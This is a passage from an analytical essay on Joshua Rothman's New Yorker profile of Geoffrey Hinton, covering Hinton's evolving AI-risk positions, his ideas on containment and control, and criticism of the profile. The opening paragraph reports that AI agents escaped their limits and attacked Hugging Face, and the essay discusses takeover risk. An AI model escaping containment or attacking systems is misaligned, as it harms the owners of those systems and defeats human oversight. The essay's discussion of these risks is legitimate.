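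Hinton told The Guardian that rogue agents communicating with each other had until recently seemed like science fiction. "And it's all happened," he said. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that The Guardian connected this remark with the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's agents carried out after escaping their limits. Agents have escaped and worked together, but that is still far from a takeover.

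### "Why don't we just unplug it?"

Rothman asks Hinton this question near the end of the profile. Hinton says it is not unreasonable to think that we would be better off without AI, just as we might have been better off without fossil fuels. "But it's not going to happen," he adds, because nations compete and AI is too useful in medicine and for military advantage. A United Nations that "really worked" might stop it, though he doubts even that. He gave much the same answer on the radio and added that it was "far too late", a phrase that became the headline of the transcript.

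Hinton declined to sign the best-known call to slow AI development, an open letter published on 29 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The letter called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, signed it, but Hinton told Rothman, "China's not going to stop developing it for six months."

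Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, quotes Hinton calling a pause in AI development "utterly unrealistic". Hinton wanted development to continue, with comparable resources going into making AI safe. He did sign the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. So he agreed with Bengio about how serious the danger was but disagreed about what anyone could do about it.

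Hinton explained his attitude toward AI to Rothman by describing how his second and third wives, who both died of cancer, faced the disease. "There's denial, and there's stoicism," he said of approaches to AI. He said that everybody's first reaction is to want to stop it, just as the first reaction to cancer is to want to cut it out, but that sometimes this is a fantasy. His second wife, Rosalind, refused surgery at first, relied on homeopathy and stayed convinced that she would soon get well. His third wife, Jackie, studied the statistics with him before deciding on treatment. Doctors had given her a year or two to live, and she lived for three, largely because of chemotherapy.

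Hinton's comparison of AI to cancer supports his conclusion less well than he suggests. Rosalind's denial led her to refuse an operation, but he associates denial about AI with wanting to intervene. Jackie, whose realism he admired, used treatment to gain time, which is also what people who want to slow AI down are trying to do. And unlike cancer, AI advances because people decide to fund and build it. Hinton would reply that no one person or country makes that decision, which is the real basis of his stoicism.

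When Rothman asked what we should do, Hinton said, "I don't know." He said we know what a solution to climate change looks like. People must either stop burning carbon or find an effective way to take carbon dioxide out of the air. He could name no equivalent solution for AI. On the radio he said, "I have no advice," except that smart young people should think hard about whether it is possible to prevent AI from ever wanting to take over.

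### From "no advice" to "slow it down"

Within two years, Hinton was backing a ban on the development of superintelligence. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* notes that he was among the more than 1,500 people who signed a call for one, organised by the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on 22 October that the signers included two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

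Hinton's remarks to Zhao two months later suggest why he may have thought his objection about China did not apply to a ban. He expects every country to keep trying to make its AI smarter, so none will accept a general pause, but he thinks they all have an interest in preventing AI from taking over. He proposed that research institutes in different countries test ways to stop AI from wanting control, each on its own country's most advanced system. They could share the methods that worked without revealing how those systems were built. The plan depends on keeping the two kinds of knowledge separate, which Hinton thinks is more or less possible.

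In the same interview he proposed that developers give AI something like maternal instincts. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. The baby has this control because evolution made the mother care about it and unable to bear its crying. Hinton wants developers to build AI that cares more about people than about itself. "We're the babies," he said, and the AI is the mother. If one AI mother went rogue, others would have to restrain it.

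This gives him a picture of a solution, which he lacked in 2023. It also means accepting that people will no longer be in charge, which he expects the heads of technology companies to dislike. But it does not solve the alignment problem, because he does not explain how to build a maternal instinct into an AI. He argues that an AI mother would not rewrite its own code to stop caring, since most human mothers would not choose to turn off their maternal instincts. By the same reasoning, an AI that cared about the wrong things would not want to change either, so developers would have to get its concerns right before it became too powerful to correct. Hinton seems to accept this. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," he told The Guardian in October 2026.

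By then he had turned to more immediate measures. In September, Wood (2026) reported in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* that Hinton considered the risk of losing control significant, while admitting that experts were guessing at the odds. His own guess is a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that this was "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that nobody would get on a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing. This is a good answer, since the decision would be the same at 5 percent or 20. It is less helpful for deciding what to do next if, as Hinton believes, humanity can't refuse to develop AI.

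In a podcast interview on 6 October 2026, described in 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), Hinton still said that AI would not stop. He wanted companies to prove that an advanced model is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must with a new medicine. He thought there might be only a year or two left to prepare. Such a rule would move the burden of proof from the public to the developer. It would do less to control models that a company uses only internally, including any that help build their successors.

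A week later he and Bengio signed an open letter on containment. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reported about 400 signers, and EFE's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* counted 420, from more than thirty countries. The signers asked for an international body that would set containment standards for models capable of hacking and keep a record of failures. According to Kervin (2026), in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*, they also wanted such models cut off from the internet by default.

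In 2023 Hinton told Rothman that it was "no use" thinking isolation would work. That earlier remark is compatible with the letter if he was talking about systems much more intelligent than people and the letter is about today's models. In the short term, he and LeCun want much the same thing, a better sandbox.

TechRadar took its headline on 4 November 2026 from Hinton's remark that we might have been better off without AI. He had already said this to Rothman, comparing AI to fossil fuels. His interviews that autumn also included a newer view, that it might take a serious accident to bring about regulation. He worried that AI could shut down financial systems or cause large power failures.

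In an interview on the American television programme *Firing Line*, which the Chinese news site 观察者网 translated that November, he also said that ordinary people should demand regulation. He had once expected superintelligence to take another ten or twenty years, but people inside the large technology companies had told him it might arrive within a few.

The biggest change concerns China. Anthropic argues that it should keep developing AI in case China gets there first. In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), an interview for Channel 4 News, Hinton was glad that the company warns about the dangers but was not convinced by this reasoning. He asked whether it was better to join a safety-minded company and hope that it wins the race, or to "just try and slow everything down anyway". Kennedy places him firmly among those who want to slow down.

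This partly reverses Hinton's position in 2023, when he cited China as a reason not to sign the pause letter. He once called a pause unrealistic, and he now thinks that slowing down is worth attempting. But he could still believe that China would ignore a six-month pause while denying that this gives an American company a good reason to race. His position also has more support than it did in 2023. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him.

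## How the profile was made and received

### Four nights on the island

Before Rothman visited Hinton, he read histories of AI and an oral history of neural networks, and bought the textbook *Deep Learning*. He couldn't follow its notation, so he took an online course in linear algebra. He told Nieman Storyboard that the course helped because Hinton sometimes explained things with equations. Rothman said in the radio programme transcribed by WNYC Studios that Hinton had quizzed him on the philosophy of mind when they first made contact.

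After one short Zoom call, Rothman held all his conversations with Hinton on the island, where he spent four nights. He could have met Hinton in Toronto, but he thought of the island and its cottage as almost a stand-in for Hinton's personality. He carried a voice recorder and a camera, and began writing out the scenes at the end of each day.

Rothman interviewed LeCun and Bengio only after visiting Hinton, because he wanted to get to know Hinton as a person before hearing about him from others. He spoke to perhaps a dozen people for his own understanding but quoted only a few, to avoid what he called "talking-head syndrome". By the time LeCun told him that the desire to dominate comes from testosterone, Rothman had left the island and could no longer raise the point with Hinton there. In the profile, Rothman answers LeCun himself, with the example of his spiders.

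Rothman had a running conversation with ChatGPT, though not to report or write the piece. He tried out metaphors on it and asked it to take on different personalities. When he mentioned writer's block to a snarky version, it replied, "Oh, Josh, a project on Geoff Hinton? How original."

### The dragonfly, the tree and the snake

Rothman wanted to write "a humanist piece" that anyone could read. He had in mind films such as *Ex Machina*, in which the scientists behind AI are cold, and he wanted to show that Hinton wasn't. So he combined the science with Hinton's life story from the first page. Hinton's father used to tell him that if he worked twice as hard, he might one day be half as good. Much later, explaining why Hinton stuck with neural networks through the lean years, Rothman writes that Hinton "would work twice as hard for twice as long".

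The profile relies heavily on three scenes from nature. As soon as Hinton brought out the dead dragonfly, Rothman knew that he would end the first section with it. He told Nieman Storyboard that it suggests AI is more like a process people set in motion than a machine they build part by part.

The comparison with felling a tree illustrates the same point more exactly. Hinton cuts a notch in a leaning cedar, makes a second cut from the other side, and lets gravity bring it down. Several pages later, Rothman writes that training a network was like this. Researchers could make cuts here and there, but then they had to let the process run. Rothman also had a second meaning in mind, which he left out of the profile. Networks are trained by a method called gradient descent, which researchers picture as walking downhill through a landscape where height represents error. The weight in the earlier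 example was going downhill in this sense as it moved from 0.5 toward 1.5.

This is the best of the three images because it correctly explains that the people who train a network do not set its weights themselves. It is also the one the magazine had to correct, with a note at the foot of Rothman's text saying that an earlier version mischaracterised how Hinton felled the tree.

The profile ends at a marina, where Hinton catches a garter snake, presents it to his partner and lets it go. On the boat ride there, Rothman thinks of AI as an Eden story in which people seized the forbidden apple by re-creating "the knowledge systems in our heads". He told Nieman Storyboard that he included the Eden passage a little tongue-in-cheek, partly to make the snake's symbolism more obvious.

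The ending is charming, but its comparison with Eden is misleading. Adam and Eve were punished for gaining knowledge, whereas the makers of neural networks have built something that works without learning much about how it works. That ignorance is a large part of what worries Hinton.

### One dominant voice

The main benefit of Rothman's method is clarity. He tried explaining backpropagation as a presidential election and as a corporate bureaucracy before he settled on the nightmarish court. He liked the court's authoritarian side, since people ultimately tell the machine what is right or wrong. The comparison fits a network learning from labeled photographs better than it fits a language model, whose predictions during its main training are checked against the next word of the text instead of a person's judgment.

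The other gain is sympathy, but it comes with drawbacks. Rothman sometimes writes from Hinton's point of view, so a sentence like "Learning, not knowledge, was the engine of intelligence" reads like a statement of fact by the narrator. Rothman told Nieman Storyboard that Hinton often says this in other words, and that quoting him there would have broken the spell.

Rothman later changes what Hinton said about feelings. Hinton described them as inclinations to act and gave a robot from 1973 as his example. Rothman then adds his own line, "To have a feeling was to want what you couldn't have." He wanted to connect the idea to the cottage and to Hinton's life there with Jackie, which had been cut short. But holding back a punch is different from longing for someone who has died. A reader moved by the longing may be more willing to attribute feelings to a robot arm than Hinton's definition alone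 would justify.

The profile gives Hinton's opponents much less room. It doesn't name the sceptics who say that neural networks learn about a world they don't inhabit. When Nieman Storyboard asked where that point came from, Rothman said he supposed it was general knowledge. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang had made a sceptical case in The New Yorker, and the online version of the profile links to his essay without mentioning him.

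LeCun is the only named person in the profile who disagrees with Hinton about risk. Bengio also appears, but he talks about intuition and words such as "thinking", so a reader would not learn that he shares Hinton's alarm. As a result, the dispute looks like a difference of temperament between two old colleagues.

Rothman also writes little about the harm AI was already doing. He gives one sentence to workers losing their jobs and mentions that data centers use power on an industrial scale. The same issue of the magazine carried an article by Eyal Press on facial recognition in policing. Discussing it with Remnick on the radio, Rothman said that the people who use such systems may not understand their limits, and that it is hard for anyone to overrule a computer's judgment. Covering the subjects in separate articles was reasonable for people who read the whole issue, but some people will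 read the profile without seeing Press's article.

### The date of the Turing Award

Rothman writes that Jackie died in April 2018 and that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won the Turing Award "that June". The award date is a year too early. The Association for Computing Machinery, which gives the award, named the three winners on 27 March 2019, according to its press release (ACM, 2019). ACM SIGAI, the association's AI group, gave the ceremony date as 15 June 2019 in *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019). The mistake probably arose because the prize was called the 2018 Turing Award.

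The mistake doesn't affect Hinton's arguments, but it changes the story. In the profile, he receives his greatest professional honor two months after his wife's death, when the real gap was about fourteen. When asked why he hadn't mentioned the award earlier in the piece, Rothman said that he wanted to keep things in order. The magazine's fact-checkers were careful enough to speak to Hinton's sister, but a 2025 copy of the profile still had the wrong date, with the correction about the tree below the text.

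### A thin record of reception

Few responses to the profile itself are on record, and much of the material comes from the magazine's own radio programme or a site about the craft of journalism. Chip Scanlan, the writing teacher who interviewed Rothman for Nieman Storyboard, called it "deeply reported, creatively structured and written with literary grace". His annotations, which cover structure, metaphors and verbs, are an excellent guide to how Rothman wrote the piece, but Scanlan was not trying to test whether Hinton is right.

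Remnick pressed Rothman harder on the New Yorker Radio Hour, in an episode WNYC Studios first broadcast on 21 November 2023. When Rothman said that Hinton, unlike Sam Altman, had no real financial stake in AI, Remnick recalled that Hinton had left Google with tens of millions of dollars. Rothman agreed that Hinton had sold a company to Google. Both men had a point, since Hinton could have made money from AI ten years earlier without still depending on it financially.

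Rothman then described Hinton's view that the technology is out there and that there is no obvious way to solve the problem. "Isn't that a little easy?" Remnick asked. Rothman replied that many people argue the best way to learn to control AI is to keep working on it, though Hinton had not made that argument to him. Remnick called this "a little fatalistic", and Rothman said Hinton would call it "stoic".

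At the end Remnick asked whether the benefits of AI outweigh the threat to humanity. "I think it's worth it," Rothman said. He reasoned that people are really smart, and that if they can build AI, they can hopefully control it in some way. He also said that he had thought of AI as just statistics before he wrote the profile, and that he had come away more impressed.

That is a surprising verdict from someone who had listened to Hinton so closely. Hinton's main warning, which he gives earlier in the same programme, is that people have learned to build these systems without learning how to control them. Rothman is entitled to disagree, but he kept his verdict out of the profile, where he writes that either Hinton or LeCun could be right.

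A reader of Max Read's technology and culture newsletter responded with more hostility less than four weeks after the profile appeared. In a letter reproduced in *Why I cover A.I. the way I do* (Read, 2023), the reader asked why The New Yorker and The New York Times ran "fawning" coverage in which journalists study algebra and accept Hinton's premise that godlike AI is inevitable. The letter does not name the profile, but the mention of algebra makes it the likely target.

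Read doubted that The New Yorker was especially fawning and pointed to Chiang's essay, which he thought sceptical "to a fault". But he also said that prestigious publications run stories for many reasons, including careerism, accident and the need to fill a space, and that publication alone is no reason to trust a story.

Rothman can hardly be faulted for learning some algebra before interviewing a computer scientist. The complaint that he accepts Hinton's premise is fairer. He stays neutral on the danger of an AI takeover, but he writes in his own voice that "if neurons can do it, then so can neural nets", which is very close to what Hinton has believed throughout his career.

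In autumn 2025, a course website at North Carolina State University hosted a copy of the profile.

### Do Hinton's warnings distract from present harms?

Some criticism concerns Hinton rather than the profile. After Hinton won the Nobel Prize, the technology critic Paris Marx wrote a column for the Toronto Star, then republished it in the newsletter Disconnect. In *Geoffrey Hinton's misguided views on AI*, Marx (2024) argues that Hinton has fallen for the "ELIZA effect". ELIZA was a simple chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. It understood nothing, but people wanted to believe that it did, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

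This is a good reason to distrust Hinton's astonishment when ChatGPT explained his joke about Fox News. It doesn't apply to experiments in which researchers look inside networks, because those don't depend on how a chatbot's answers strike anyone. Marx also says Hinton infers that artificial networks must work like brains from the fact that researchers modelled them on brains. In the profile, Hinton instead argues from what good prediction requires, and much of his fear comes from the ways digital systems differ from brains.

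Marx also argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's environmental damage and its use against marginalised people. The linguist Emily Bender told Marx that people like Hinton would rather fight an "imaginary sci-fi villain" than look at their own part in present harms. When CNN asked Hinton about such concerns in May 2023, he said they "weren't as existentially serious".

Hinton does warn about other dangers, including autonomous weapons, and Rothman said on the radio that Hinton was very worried about job loss. According to Toronto Life, Hinton told the British prime minister's advisers to consider a universal basic income and discussed penalties for AI-made disinformation with Senator Bernie Sanders. Marx also offers no evidence that worrying about one danger makes people neglect another.

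But this is only a partial reply. Marx and Bender were talking about people AI was already harming, and the dangers on Hinton's list lay mostly in the future. A warning about Putin's weapons doesn't help someone the police arrest because a system matched the wrong face.

Toronto Life's own profile of Hinton, in its December 2023 issue, includes a similar objection from Nick Frosst, who likes Hinton and was his first employee at Google's Toronto AI lab. Frosst says that if you think AI might kill everybody within a few years, "it's really hard to talk about anything else". He would rather hear governments discuss how the job market will change. He may be right, but he also has an interest in calmer talk because he co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses.

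The magazine's writer talked with Hinton for two hours at his home and later watched him speak in Las Vegas. Hinton made many of the same points there as on the island, including the comparison with animals that people eat, the subgoal of getting more control, and the wish that AI were more like climate change. Rothman's four nights therefore did little to change the argument, but they gave him a much fuller explanation of how neural networks learn and a fuller portrait of Hinton.

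Toronto Life covers the debate and the effects of Hinton's warnings better. It quotes David Duvenaud, a Toronto colleague who thinks people could lose control without any machine trying to seize it, as companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to keep up with their rivals. LeCun's remark about testosterone doesn't apply to that scenario. The magazine also reports that a mother in Oxfordshire wrote to Hinton because her 17-year-old daughter had read his warnings and had not slept for four days. He replied that the future was very uncertain but that, given what he believes, it would be irresponsible not to speak out.

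### Rothman's later work on AI

Rothman went on to write a weekly New Yorker column, Open Questions, and in 2025 he returned to A.I. with the essay "Are We Taking A.I. Seriously Enough?" He discussed it with Remnick in WNYC Studios' *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*. Remnick thought Rothman was more optimistic than Hinton and asked how he could be so calm. Rothman replied that he was "pretty freaked out about it."

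He had said in 2023 that Hinton's view freaked him out, but he hoped then that the people clever enough to build AI would be able to control it. By 2025 he had changed his mind about who should act. He was uneasy that scientists and business people were, in effect, deciding for everyone what AI should do. He described two possible futures. In one, AI learns to improve itself and leaves people little chance to intervene. He called this the scenario Hinton worries about, "and it's real". In the other, progress takes longer and there is time to make laws.

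His examples had also moved closer to ordinary life. He talked about software that sets prison sentences or decides who qualifies for Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and about chatbots that pretend to be adults when talking to children. He said schools were only now discussing a ban on phones, years after phones had changed childhood, and he wanted parents and teachers to speak up about AI sooner.
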